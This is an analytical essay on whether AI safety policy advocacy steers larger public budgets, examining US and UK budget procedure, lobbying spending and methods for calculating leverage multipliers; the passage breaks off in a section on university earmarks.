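# Does AI Policy Work Steer Much Larger Public Budgets? How the Leverage Argument Works and Where It Fails

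## What the leverage argument says

The leverage argument is a case for funding political advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The argument is that a few policy staff, or a small advocacy budget, can steer far larger sums of public money, so a dollar given to an advocate may do more than a dollar given to a researcher. Many donors who find it persuasive belong to effective altruism, a movement that compares charitable projects by the good they do per dollar.

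Australia offers an example. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy*, a notice from a large American funder, lists two grants totalling $582,000 over two years to Good Ancestors, a group that lobbies on catastrophic risks. In March 2025 the group coordinated an election campaign asking the next government to set up an AI safety institute (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*). The government announced one that November, with funding of A$29.9 million over four years according to AAP's *AI on a budget*, which is tens of times the grants at recent exchange rates. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presented the decision as a response to calls the campaigners had been making since 2023. A supporter commenting on *Good Ancestor Australia again*, a Good Ancestors fundraising page, praised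 the group's "leverage into existing processes with the Federal Australian government". But Australia had already promised an institute under an international declaration signed in Seoul in 2024, as the campaign's own launch notice pointed out, so the government might have set one up without prompting.

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Public budgets are large compared with what private donors can give.
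2. Few people work on the particular budget lines that matter for AI safety.
3. A small effort can therefore change those lines.
4. The changed spending reduces the risk that worried the advocates.

The leverage multiplier is the public money divided by the cost of the advocacy. It is "naive" if nothing has been subtracted or discounted. A large naive multiplier shows only that the public money is much greater than the cost of the advocacy. The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises, and the Australian figures are not evidence for or against either.

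### Three versions

The simplest version of the argument asks a government to increase a budget line already labelled as safety. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, proposed up to A$100 million a year for the new institute and called it "a rounding error against a $735 billion budget". A$100 million is only about 0.014 per cent of that budget, but it is also roughly thirteen times what the institute receives in an average year, and an official who has to find the money is more likely to notice the second comparison.

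Advocates can instead change what an existing research budget pays for, without increasing the total. Suppose an agency spends $500 million a year on AI research and agrees to reserve 2 per cent of it for safety. That redirects $10 million a year without the legislature voting any new money. This approach is attractive because research budgets are much larger than safety budgets. But the agency gives up whatever else the $10 million would have bought, and the people who expected to benefit from that spending probably lose out.

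The last version works through procurement. Governments buy AI systems, and a contract can require the supplier to submit to independent tests or report accidents. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Advocates who won a testing clause in an agreement of that size could say that they had influenced $200 million. But the clause would not redirect any money, because the department would be buying the same product, and it might spend less than the ceiling. The advocates would have changed the supplier's conduct, perhaps including how it handles the systems it sells to everyone else, and a multiplier based on the contract's value doesn't measure that change.

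### How a legislature commits money

All three versions depend on budget procedure, and claims of success often use its terms loosely. In the United States, Congress acts in two steps. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues a programme and permits spending on it, often up to a stated ceiling, but provides no money. An appropriation grants the money for a purpose in a given year. Advocates can win an authorisation of, say, $50 million, and the programme can still receive nothing. The National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy bill, is an authorisation; a separate appropriations act provides the money.

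The topline is the fixed total that a budget's lines must fit within. The House and Senate appropriations committees divide an overall sum among twelve subcommittees, each with its own bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI systems, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so its money comes from the same subcommittee's share as money for the Justice Department and NASA. Unless that share grows, an extra $10 million for CAISI means $10 million less for something else in the bill.

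An earmark sets aside part of a sum for a named use. In Washington the word usually means money that a member of Congress requested for a particular project or place. Writers on public finance use it more loosely for any instruction to spend a given amount on a given thing, which is the sense that matters for AI safety. Committees often put such instructions in the report that accompanies a bill rather than in the bill itself. Agencies mostly follow them, but more by custom than legal duty.

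Britain has near equivalents, but different people control them. The Treasury's spending review sets limits for each department several years ahead, which serve as a topline. Parliament grants the money each year by approving the government's Estimates and passing a Supply and Appropriation Act. The closest equivalent to an authorisation is an Act that gives a department standing power to spend on a service, and the closest to an earmark is a ring-fence, a sum that the Treasury or the department bars from other uses. The House of Commons cannot vote a department more than the government has asked for. A British advocate therefore has to persuade ministers and officials, preferably before a spending review closes, whereas an American one may win a budget line by persuading a few committee members and their staff.

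### How large the sums are

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, is the usual example of a well-funded safety body. AAP puts its budget at $120 million a year, apparently in Australian dollars (about £60 million). The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says the 2025 spending review gave UK AISI around A$460 million. The two figures agree if the larger one covers about four years.

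There is no official count of philanthropic spending, but a few grants give a sense of its size. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) granted nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship; $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems; and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field.

| Budget | Size | Basis |
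|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research, defence excluded | roughly $3 billion a year | order of magnitude for the mid-2020s; agencies differ in what they class as AI |
| CAISI | $10 million | line set by Congress |
| UK AISI | about A$120 million a year | AAP |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | AAP |
| Three philanthropic AI safety grants of 2025 | about $102 million | Coefficient Giving; may cover more than one year |
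| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19 billion | ADM+S Centre |

These sums complicate the first premise. The federal government spends far more on AI research than private donors give to AI safety, so a campaign to redirect research money does have a large budget to draw on. But CAISI's budget line is about a tenth of three grants from one foundation. An American campaign to enlarge the safety line is so far trying to move less money than philanthropists already spend, so its case has to rest on how far the line could grow or on what a government body can do that a charity can't.

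### The advocates' case

Jason Green-Lowe made one of the fullest cases for advocacy in 2025. He was then executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that pressed Congress for binding AI safety law and has since closed for lack of funds. His seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, starts from the premise that without people working to promote them, "policy ideas have almost no chance of overcoming political opposition and political inertia". He estimates that the field employs three governance researchers for every advocate and thinks this ratio is backwards, because research changes the law only when somebody takes it to a legislator.

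He used CAIP as evidence of what a small team can do. In less than two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. Several invited it to propose AI safety measures for the 2026 appropriations and the defence authorisation, and it sent in fifteen proposals. Green-Lowe calls these essentially the only two bills that Congress must pass every year. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill with $5 million for customer checks at laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The lack of other endorsers is good evidence for the second premise, because many people in the field say they care about the bill's purpose.

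The evidence for the third premise is much weaker. Meetings and invitations show only access. None of the three bills that CAIP amended became law, which Green-Lowe blames on a historically unproductive Congress. The fifteen proposals were still pending when he wrote.

Green-Lowe's reasons for not concentrating on budget lines are more damaging to the leverage argument, although he did not offer them as an objection to it. He says CAIP did not focus on funding for NIST or for the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power for academics, because those bills already had broad support and would probably pass once Congress turned to them. CAIP could do little about when that happened, and other groups were already focused on the subject. On this account, one more advocate would have made the funding only slightly more likely. Green-Lowe wanted mandatory audits of the most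 advanced systems instead. He justifies the expense by the "enormous benefits of even a small chance of preventing misaligned superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people and pursuing goals that nobody intended. A donor can accept all of this and still have no reason to expect much from a campaign for a larger appropriation.

Another argument, which circulated among effective altruist donors in 2026, compares spending on lobbying. Its advocates say the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, the largest AI safety group that can lobby without limit, spent $310,000. The fund is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for non-profits that may lobby as much as they like but whose donors get no tax deduction. The advocates conclude that because the gap is so large, the next dollar is worth more in lobbying than in research.

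The $100 million figure is about right for total lobbying by technology companies, but it is misleading as a figure for AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a similar total for technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* breaks down Bloomberg's figures by company, including $26.3 million from Meta, $17.9 million from Amazon, $13.1 million from Alphabet, $9.4 million from Microsoft and $4.9 million from Nvidia. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that these companies also lobby on many other issues, including digital taxes, trade, privacy and copyright. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* gives a total of $71 million for a shorter list of eight companies.

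Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates spending on AI lobbying alone at almost $130 million for 2025. This counts what clients paid outside lobbying firms but omits the companies' own lobbyists. It may also overstate the AI share, because a firm that lists AI among several issues does not have to divide its fee between them. Some of the clients are also opponents of the AI companies. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection from them, paid lobbyists over $1 million. So neither total measures the AI industry's spending on AI policy, and disclosure rules make that amount impossible to determine.

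The $310,000 is the advocates' own figure. It covers lobbying by one group, whose priorities include American chip manufacturing and hardware security as well as AI safety. Even if only a tenth of the companies' $100 million had concerned AI, they would have outspent the fund by about thirty to one. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025.

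The implications for a donor are less clear. The first dollars may achieve a lot because the work is neglected, or nothing because the opponent is well funded. The industry puts much of its effort into regulation, chip exports and copyright, where its money is at stake, and a $10 million budget line for a testing institute threatens little of that money. The spending gap is therefore better evidence about the odds of passing a safety law than about the odds of winning an appropriation.

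### Advocacy is no longer cheap

The safety side also didn't stay short of money for long. In June 2026 Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million of the total. The $80 million is more than 250 times the $310,000 in the donors' comparison.

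Three political action committees (PACs) are tied to the group: one backs Republicans, one backs Democrats and one is bipartisan. Their main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) funded by technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation. It held $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to affiliates (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). The bipartisan Public First PAC held about $494,000 on the same date, but it had raised $3.4 million in the quarter and transferred nearly all of it, so the difference in cash on hand isn't good evidence of the old imbalance.

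Individuals have started donating too. Anthropic's employees had made 302 campaign donations worth over $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic itself is hard to count on either side. It has spent just over $5.1 million on lobbyists since 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, and Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* groups it with Nvidia and OpenAI as major AI players that had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. But it also supplied about a quarter of the money that Public First Action had raised by June.

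Most of the $80 million is for elections and the fight over regulation, so only part of it could count as the cost of winning a budget line. A campaign for CAISI's appropriation may still need only a few salaries. But if legislators vote for safety money partly because they expect that support at the polls, some of the election spending belongs in the cost, and a multiplier based only on the lobbyist's salary is too high. The second premise has also weakened. The early campaigns worked in a nearly empty field, but a donor in late 2026 is adding to one that already has tens of millions of dollars, so the early campaigns' return per dollar is a poor guide to the return on the next dollar.

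## How the multiplier is calculated

People usually calculate leverage by dividing the money won by the cost of the campaign, and sometimes multiply the result by a probability. Careers advisers have instead divided a government's budget by the number of officials who handle it. Another method adds up every contract that a new purchasing rule covers. The same work can look thousands of times more productive under one method than under another.

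### Dividing the win by the cost

The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), an American group that urges foundations to fund advocacy, published one of the larger calculations of the simplest kind. Ranghelli's *Leveraging Limited Dollars* covers 110 non-profits in 13 states. It adds up $26.6 billion in benefits from policies that these groups helped to win over five years and divides it by the $231 million they spent on advocacy and organising. The result is $115 in benefits for every dollar spent, with a range from $89 in North Carolina to $157 in New Mexico.

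Much of the $26.6 billion isn't public money. The total includes minimum wage increases, which employers pay for, savings to state governments, and new spending on schools and housing. NCRP also didn't subtract the value of what the money would otherwise have bought. The Center for Effective Government's *NCRP Report Confirms Return on Investment in Advocacy* describes the calculation as the dollar value of the successes divided by the dollars invested.

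*Measuring the Impacts of Advocacy and Community Organizing* (Ranghelli, 2009) explains that groups reported only wins in which they had led or played a significant part. NCRP then independently checked each win, the group's role in it and its dollar value, and pooled the results for each place so that no single group claimed them. These checks are good evidence that the groups took part, but they can't show whether the money would have come without them. If a legislature was already 90 per cent likely to pay for a housing programme, NCRP's method still counts the whole sum, as if the groups had raised the probability from 0 to 1.

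The questionnaire also invited groups to list budget cuts they had prevented, where the same assumption can cause even larger errors. The White House's fiscal 2027 request included a $993 million cut to NIST, but FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* notes that Congress had largely ignored earlier proposals to cut the agency. An advocate who claimed $993 million for stopping the cut would mostly be taking credit for something Congress was likely to do anyway.

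### Adding a probability

Large funders know that most policy campaigns fail, and they put up with long odds because the sums are so big. Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* argues that even a small percentage effect on government spending could justify a huge outlay by a philanthropist. To compare such bets with other grants, its staff make rough estimates of the following form, which Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, sets out:

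Return = (benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success) / cost

The funder wants a return of slightly over 2,000, meaning a dollar of grant money should do as much good as about $2,000 given to people who earn $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's older rule of thumb was a return of more than 100 on grants that mainly benefit Americans. A campaign that cost $1 million and saved the government $100 million would only match that older threshold, so a naive multiplier of 100 isn't necessarily impressive.

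The chance of success is easy to confuse with the change in probability that a campaign causes. Suppose a $10 million budget line has a 60 per cent chance of passing with a campaign and a 55 per cent chance without one. Multiplying the budget by the chance of success gives $6 million, but multiplying it by the change of 5 percentage points gives $0.5 million, a twelfth as much.

Hickman's guide deals with part of this problem through the number of years. For benefits with no natural end, staff assume that they would have come eventually without the grant, and count only the time by which the grant brought them forward. The default is five years, or less in an active area where somebody else would probably have done the work. Where several funders pay, each takes credit in proportion to its share of the cost if the shares are known, and otherwise staff make a judgement. (Shapley values are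 a more formal way of dividing credit.)

The staff's forecasts seem fairly good. Hickman reports an internal review of about 1,000 predictions, in which events that staff had given about a 40 per cent chance happened about 35 per cent of the time. But someone can forecast accurately whether a bill will pass and still be wrong about whether the grantee made any difference, so this record is little evidence of how well staff estimate the change in probability.

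Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also used a success rate in an estimate for government programmes. In 2024 it granted $6.4 million to the Innovation in Government Initiative, which helps governments adopt anti-poverty programmes that have done well in trials. It expected the grant to launch about forty programmes. At past success rates, about fifteen of them would expand, attracting up to $70 million in further funding. Dividing that by the grant gives a multiplier of at most about 11. This accounts for programmes that don't expand, but not for expansions that governments would have paid for anyway or for what the $70 million would otherwise have done. When Founders Pledge assesses charities that raise money for other charities, it does distinguish between a gross multiplier and an expected net one.

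### Budget per official

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers, has used a quite different calculation in its guide *Policy-oriented government jobs*. It divides the British government's budget of £802 billion by the number of civil servants, which gives £2 million a year for each of 419,400 officials. Dividing it by only the 5,100 most senior officials gives £157 million each. The charity then guesses that a talented official could improve how well a budget is spent by 1 to 10 per cent, which might be worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in an important area.

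The £2 million and the £157 million are averages, so they don't measure what would change if an applicant took the job. Suppose ten officials oversee $1 billion, or $100 million each. If an eleventh joins them, the average falls to about $91 million, even if the government spends the money exactly as before. If five of the original ten resign, the average doubles, but the resignations don't make the remaining five twice as persuasive. The marginal effect of taking the job is the difference between what the government would do with the applicant in the post and what it would do with whoever would otherwise have had it. 80,000 Hours recognises this and warns readers that they need to be better than the marginal civil servant.

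The marginal effect can also be much larger than the average. 80,000 Hours interviewed an official who, during a Treasury review, had determined how £250 million was spent because ministers were looking only at bigger sums. But many of the officials it interviewed felt they had little influence. The guide's table also counts the same money more than once, since it divides the whole budget among all officials and then again among the senior ones.

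A British civil servant answering the Effective Altruism Forum question *How high impact are UK policy career paths* made the calculation more cautious by assuming that politics had already settled 99 per cent of an £850 billion budget. The remaining £8.5 billion comes to £340,000 for each of about 25,000 policy officials. The same answer gives £34 million for each of about 200 Treasury officials who oversee spending, but £8.5 billion divided by 200 is £42.5 million. The discount makes the figures more believable, but they are still averages.

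80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* comes closer to a marginal estimate for American committee staff. It reports that government employees described several occasions when a single appropriations committee staffer raised or lowered an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior employee thought an extra $100 million for great government programmes was worth about $50 million for similarly promising work outside government. The employees were recalling large changes, and there is no count of the staffers who tried to change a budget and failed.

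A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, gives budgets and staff numbers but asks a better question: whether an office controls money or can reliably influence those who do. The offices around the president have about 2,000 staff and propose a budget of roughly $6 trillion, so the older method would credit each staff member with $3 billion a year. The guide doesn't make that calculation, and it notes that programmes such as Social Security and Medicare take up most of what agencies spend.

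An advocate outside government can learn even less from these averages, because meeting a Treasury official who oversees £34 million of flexible spending may not change how any of it is spent.

### Counting every contract

Purchasing rules can produce the largest multipliers. The White House asked for $75.7 billion for civilian information technology in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop. If advocates spent $0.5 million and won a clause requiring safety tests in every civilian technology contract, they could divide $75.7 billion by $0.5 million and claim a multiplier of about 151,000.

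Nearly all of that money would buy the same things as before. For example, the request includes $4.2 billion for a health records system at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a test designed for advanced AI models would have little effect on most of that spending. The request is also only the White House's opening proposal to Congress.

A sensible estimate counts only the spending that the rule changes. To continue the invented case, suppose that 2 per cent of the $75.7 billion, or about $1.5 billion, buys AI systems that need testing. If suppliers of four-fifths of those systems already run adequate tests, the rule affects only the remaining contracts, worth about $300 million. If the new tests cost 5 per cent of that amount, the rule adds about $15 million of testing, and the multiplier falls from 151,000 to 30.

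Even the $15 million may not be public money. Suppliers might absorb the cost or raise their prices, which would leave departments with less to spend on other technology. The rule might also shift some contracts to a different supplier. Those contracts would count as redirected money, but the government would still be buying an AI system, and the gain in safety would be only the difference between the two suppliers' products.

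### How GiveWell counts government money

GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, has worked on a similar problem for more than a decade because many of its charities depend on government staff or funds. It explains its methods with an invented charity that spends $5,000 on pills. The purchase is certain to make the government spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the combined spending saves 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

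GiveWell has treated the government's money in three ways:

| Treatment | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everybody's costs equally (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Discount the government's costs by half (2014 to 2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would otherwise have saved (from late 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | about $6.67 |

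The discount is 50 per cent because the government's other project costs $20 a life, twice as much as the pill programme. Unlike all three, a naive leverage claim would divide the charity's $5,000 by the full 1,000 lives and get $5 a life.

GiveWell prefers the last treatment in the table because it compares what happens if the charity acts with what happens if it doesn't. The choice of treatment can change a donor's decision. Suppose the donor could instead give the $5,000 to another charity that saves a life for every $7, or about 714 lives. The pills are better, because they add 750. A donor who relied on the $7.50 figure would choose the other charity and save fewer people. The naive figure can cause the opposite mistake. If the other charity could save a life for $6, it would save about 833 people, but a donor who believed that the pills cost $5 a life would still buy the pills.

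To use this method on real programmes, GiveWell needed a value for the government's other spending. In 2018 its best guess, which it called very rough, was that such spending was about 75 per cent as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. With these adjustments, the Against Malaria Foundation looked 20 per cent less cost-effective than it did with all costs counted equally, because GiveWell expected it to crowd out some other funders. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, looked twice as cost-effective. Its programmes got about 60 per cent of their resources from governments and drug companies, yet the adjustment was still only a factor of two, far smaller than NCRP's 115.

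GiveWell later replaced the single benchmark with separate estimates for different kinds of spending. It now assigns 0.0051 units of value to each government dollar that malaria, vitamin A and immunisation programmes would displace. For deworming the figure is 0.0035, because GiveWell assumes more of the displaced money would have gone to schools. A dollar given as cash is worth 0.0034 units. On these estimates, government money is worth about 1 to 1.5 times as much as cash transfers. That is noticeably more than in 2018, so a charity gets less credit for attracting it.

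GiveWell also estimates the chance that somebody else would have paid. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* uses the example of a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell puts the chance that one of two large international funders would pay for it instead at 20 per cent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 per cent in Togo. It values money from one of these funders, the Global Fund, at about 14 per cent as much as money spent on the malaria programme. If that value held for both funders, GiveWell's grant would keep about 83 per cent of its apparent value in Sokoto and only 44 per cent in Togo. In 2024 a GiveWell staff member called such probabilities "necessarily subjective guesses".

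GiveWell had long been suspicious of large multipliers. Its *Leverage in charity* (2011) imagines 50 million donors who each give $1 on condition that all the others do, so that each could claim leverage of 50 million to one. GiveWell argues that the higher the claimed leverage, the more likely it is that the other party is using the donor's money to save its own. A funder that covers 90 per cent of a project, for example, might well have covered the rest. Advocacy carries a similar risk. A government that readily votes a large sum was probably going to vote it anyway, but a small campaign for that spending would still be credited with a very large multiplier.

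### The full formula

A fuller calculation follows GiveWell's current method in counting only the campaign's cost as a cost and subtracting the government's other use of the money from the benefit:

M = (B × Δp / C) × [a(qr − d) − k]

- B is the budget at stake, meaning the difference between the line if the campaign wins and the line if it loses. If advocates want to raise a line from $10 million to $15 million, B is $5 million.
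- Δp is the change in the probability of getting that money because of the campaign.
- C is the campaign's cost.
- a is the additional share, the part of B that raises total spending on the purpose and doesn't merely replace money already going there.
- q is the relevant share, the part that pays for work on the risk the advocates care about.
- r is the value of a relevant public dollar compared with a dollar spent by a philanthropic AI safety funder.
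- d is the value of what the government would otherwise have bought with a dollar, in the same unit.
- k is the harm, per dollar of the safety line, from extra spending on AI capabilities that the campaign also brought about.

M is measured in philanthropic safety dollars, so an M of 1 means that a dollar spent on the campaign does as much good as a dollar that a philanthropic funder spends directly on AI safety. If M is below 1, the donor would do more good by giving directly to safety work. If M is below 0, the campaign does harm.

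The additional share multiplies both qr and d. Suppose a new $10 million line replaces $4 million that an agency was already spending on the same work. Safety work then grows by only $6 million, and because the agency can spend the freed $4 million elsewhere, other programmes also lose only $6 million. The harm from capability spending is outside the inner brackets because a campaign can encourage that spending even if the safety line adds nothing new.

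The multiplier depends heavily on these factors. In a hypothetical case, a campaign costs $0.5 million and seeks $10 million, so its naive multiplier is 20. Displaced value is 0.05 and capability harm is zero.

| | Cautious assumptions | Favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability (Δp) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Additional share (a) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Relevant share (q) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Relative value (r) | 0.4 | 1 |
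| M | 0.15 | 6.75 |

In the cautious case, B × Δp / C is 2 and the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05) = 0.075, so the result is 0.15. In the favourable case, the two parts are 10 and 0.675, so the result is 6.75. None of the cautious assumptions is extreme, but together they reduce a multiplier of 20 to 0.15, which means the campaign does about a seventh as much good as giving the money directly to safety work.

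The two results differ by a factor of 45. The change in probability contributes a factor of 5, the value of the spending minus the value of its other use contributes another 5, and the additional share contributes the remaining 1.8. An advocate defending a high multiplier therefore needs evidence on what the money will buy as much as on the campaign's influence. To reach an M of 1, the campaign would have to raise the probability by about 67 percentage points if everything else takes its cautious value, but only by 7 or 8 points if everything else takes its favourable value.

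Capability harm matters most when the other assumptions are pessimistic. Setting k to 0.1 lowers the favourable result from 6.75 to 5.75, which wouldn't deter many donors, but it lowers the cautious result from 0.15 to −0.05, which means the campaign does net harm.

The expected value of M also depends on which assumptions go together. If the cautious and favourable cases are equally likely, it is 3.45. But campaigns may find it easiest to win vague requests that fund little relevant work. If the high change in probability therefore goes with the cautious spending values, and the low change with the favourable ones, M is either 0.75 or 1.35 and its expected value is only 1.05. That is more than two-thirds lower, although each assumption is as likely as before. Multiplying together a best guess for each factor can easily miss this effect.

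### How many years to count

A budget line often lasts for more than a year, and advocates can multiply their result several times by counting the later years. There is a reasonable case for counting some of them, because agencies build on last year's budget and closing a new institute is harder than refusing to create it. But Congress has to vote for a US budget line again every year.

Hickman's guide suggests two ways to limit the years of benefit that staff count. If a benefit may end because the policy might change after the next election or in the next budget, staff estimate how long it will last. For example, a budget line with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each year lasts five years on average. If the benefit would have come later anyway, staff count only the years by which the work brought it forward.

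An appropriation may need both limits. The cleanest way to apply them is to estimate the change in probability for each year, multiply it by that year's budget, and add up the results. Suppose a campaign gives a $10 million annual budget line a 60 per cent chance of existing in each of the next five years. Without the campaign, the chance would be 10 per cent in the first year, 30 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and 60 per cent after that, as politicians grew more interested in the subject. The changes are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the campaign is responsible for an expected $9 million, compared with the $50 million an advocate would claim by counting five full years. The $9 million replaces B × Δp in the formula.

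If Australia's government would have set up the same institute a year later without any campaign, the campaigners brought forward one year's share of the A$29.9 million in four-year funding, about A$7.5 million. The one-year delay is an assumption, but claiming the full sum assumes there would have been no institute without the campaign.

The cost has to cover the same period as the benefit. If a group pays a Washington lobbyist to defend the budget line every year, the lobbyist's salary belongs in C. Benefits beyond the first few years are hard to estimate, and even GiveWell handles them by judgement. It thinks philanthropists may do a lot of good by demonstrating programmes that governments later adopt, but in 2018 it left this out of its calculations and considered it separately.

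### The campaigns that lost

Advocates tend to publish a campaign's cost if it wins. Suppose ten groups each spend $0.5 million trying to secure a different $10 million budget line, and one succeeds. The winner can report a multiplier of 20, but the multiplier for all ten groups together is 2. A donor choosing among them beforehand should have expected 2, unless the donor could tell which would win.

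NCRP avoided part of this bias. Ranghelli asked each group for its whole advocacy budget over five years, so the $231 million includes what the groups spent on campaigns they lost. It leaves out what unsuccessful groups outside the 110 spent, and what coalition partners outside the study spent on the winning campaigns. In its questionnaire, NCRP asked for each group's "top five" successes, with dollar values where possible. It also asked for the story of a campaign the group had lost and why it was "still a valuable experience", but losses didn't affect the total benefits. Some omissions worked against the groups, since NCRP also left out smaller wins and gains that it couldn't price, such as civil rights protections.

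A fair multiplier for AI safety would include the money that Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy spent on bills that never became law. It would also include spending on unsuccessful work by groups that never published an account of it, which is much harder to find.

No general study of policy campaigns is available to correct for this. *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* reports that Coefficient Giving staff asked several specialists, including the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Steven Teles, whether anyone had studied a large number of philanthropic attempts to change policy. The staff concluded that they were unlikely to find such work. They also found that the largest and most prominent claims of impact were generally the hardest to assess.

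Funders could collect some of the evidence themselves. Logging predictions in advance, as Hickman describes, keeps the failures on record. GiveWell has occasionally checked how often programmes it declined to support found money elsewhere, and an AI safety funder could do the same with budget requests. Suppose that 40 per cent of requests backed by a paid campaign succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of similar requests without one. The change in probability would be only about 0.1, not 0.4. Even that comparison could mislead, because advocates choose their requests. If they pick requests that already have support in Congress, the true effect is smaller than 0.1, and if they take on hard cases, it is larger.

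## What lobbying for research money has been measured to return

Different people can change a US budget line at each stage before an agency can spend the money. The table shows these stages for a request to increase CAISI's funding in a fiscal year that begins on 1 October.

| Stage | Usual timing | Who decides | What an advocate can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency request | From the previous spring to about February | NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office | A higher figure in the president's budget |
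| Members' letters | March and April | Individual members of Congress | A letter asking the subcommittee for an amount or a form of words |
| Subcommittee draft | Late spring and summer | The subcommittee's chair and staff | A larger line in the bill |
| Report language | The same weeks | The same people | An instruction on how NIST should use its money |
| Final negotiation | September to December, often later | Leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees | The better of the two chambers' versions |
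| Spending plan | The weeks after the law passes | NIST, with the committees watching | A share of any money that the law left open |

*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, a 2002 working paper by the business school researchers de Figueiredo and Silverman, reports that universities seeking money follow much the same calendar. They settle their requests with a lobbyist in January, approach their local members of Congress in March and April, and push again after the August recess. Requests don't carry over, so the universities start again the next January.

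A win at one stage may be lost at the next. Signing a letter takes members little effort, and subcommittees receive far more requests than they can meet, so a signed letter shows only that an office was willing to ask. A figure in the subcommittee's draft means more, but the other chamber may propose a lower one, and negotiators may settle somewhere in between. The spending plan can matter even when Congress has approved no new money. If the law gives NIST's laboratories one large sum, NIST's managers decide how much of it reaches a particular team, and a call from a committee staffer may change their decision.

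### Paying for staff

Donors can also pay for people to work in the offices that make these decisions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, pays the salaries of fellows who work on AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort, according to Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

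By then more than a dozen AI fellows had placements. Some worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and others at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal each had a fellow. These offices are influential, but most write laws or run programmes and don't appropriate money. Of the four senators, only Heinrich then sat on the Appropriations Committee. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, including its AI research provisions. The science parts of that act mostly authorised spending rather than appropriating it.

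Politico's reporting establishes access and suggests that fellows help write AI bills, but it doesn't trace any appropriation to a fellow. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional technology fellows, so an office without a Horizon fellow might have found somebody similar. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. His worry and the donors' hope both assume that fellows change what an office does. Testing that would require comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

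To break even, the $3 million would have had to add $3 million in expected appropriations, for example by making a $10 million budget line 30 percentage points more likely. One fellow in the right subcommittee office could conceivably do that, but a dozen in offices with no say over the line probably couldn't. Some of the cohort also worked on other subjects.

### University earmarks

Lobbying is much easier to study when Congress names the recipient of the money, as it did with academic earmarks. These funded projects at specific universities without the peer review that most federal research grants go through. They grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, when they made up about a tenth of federal funding for academic research.

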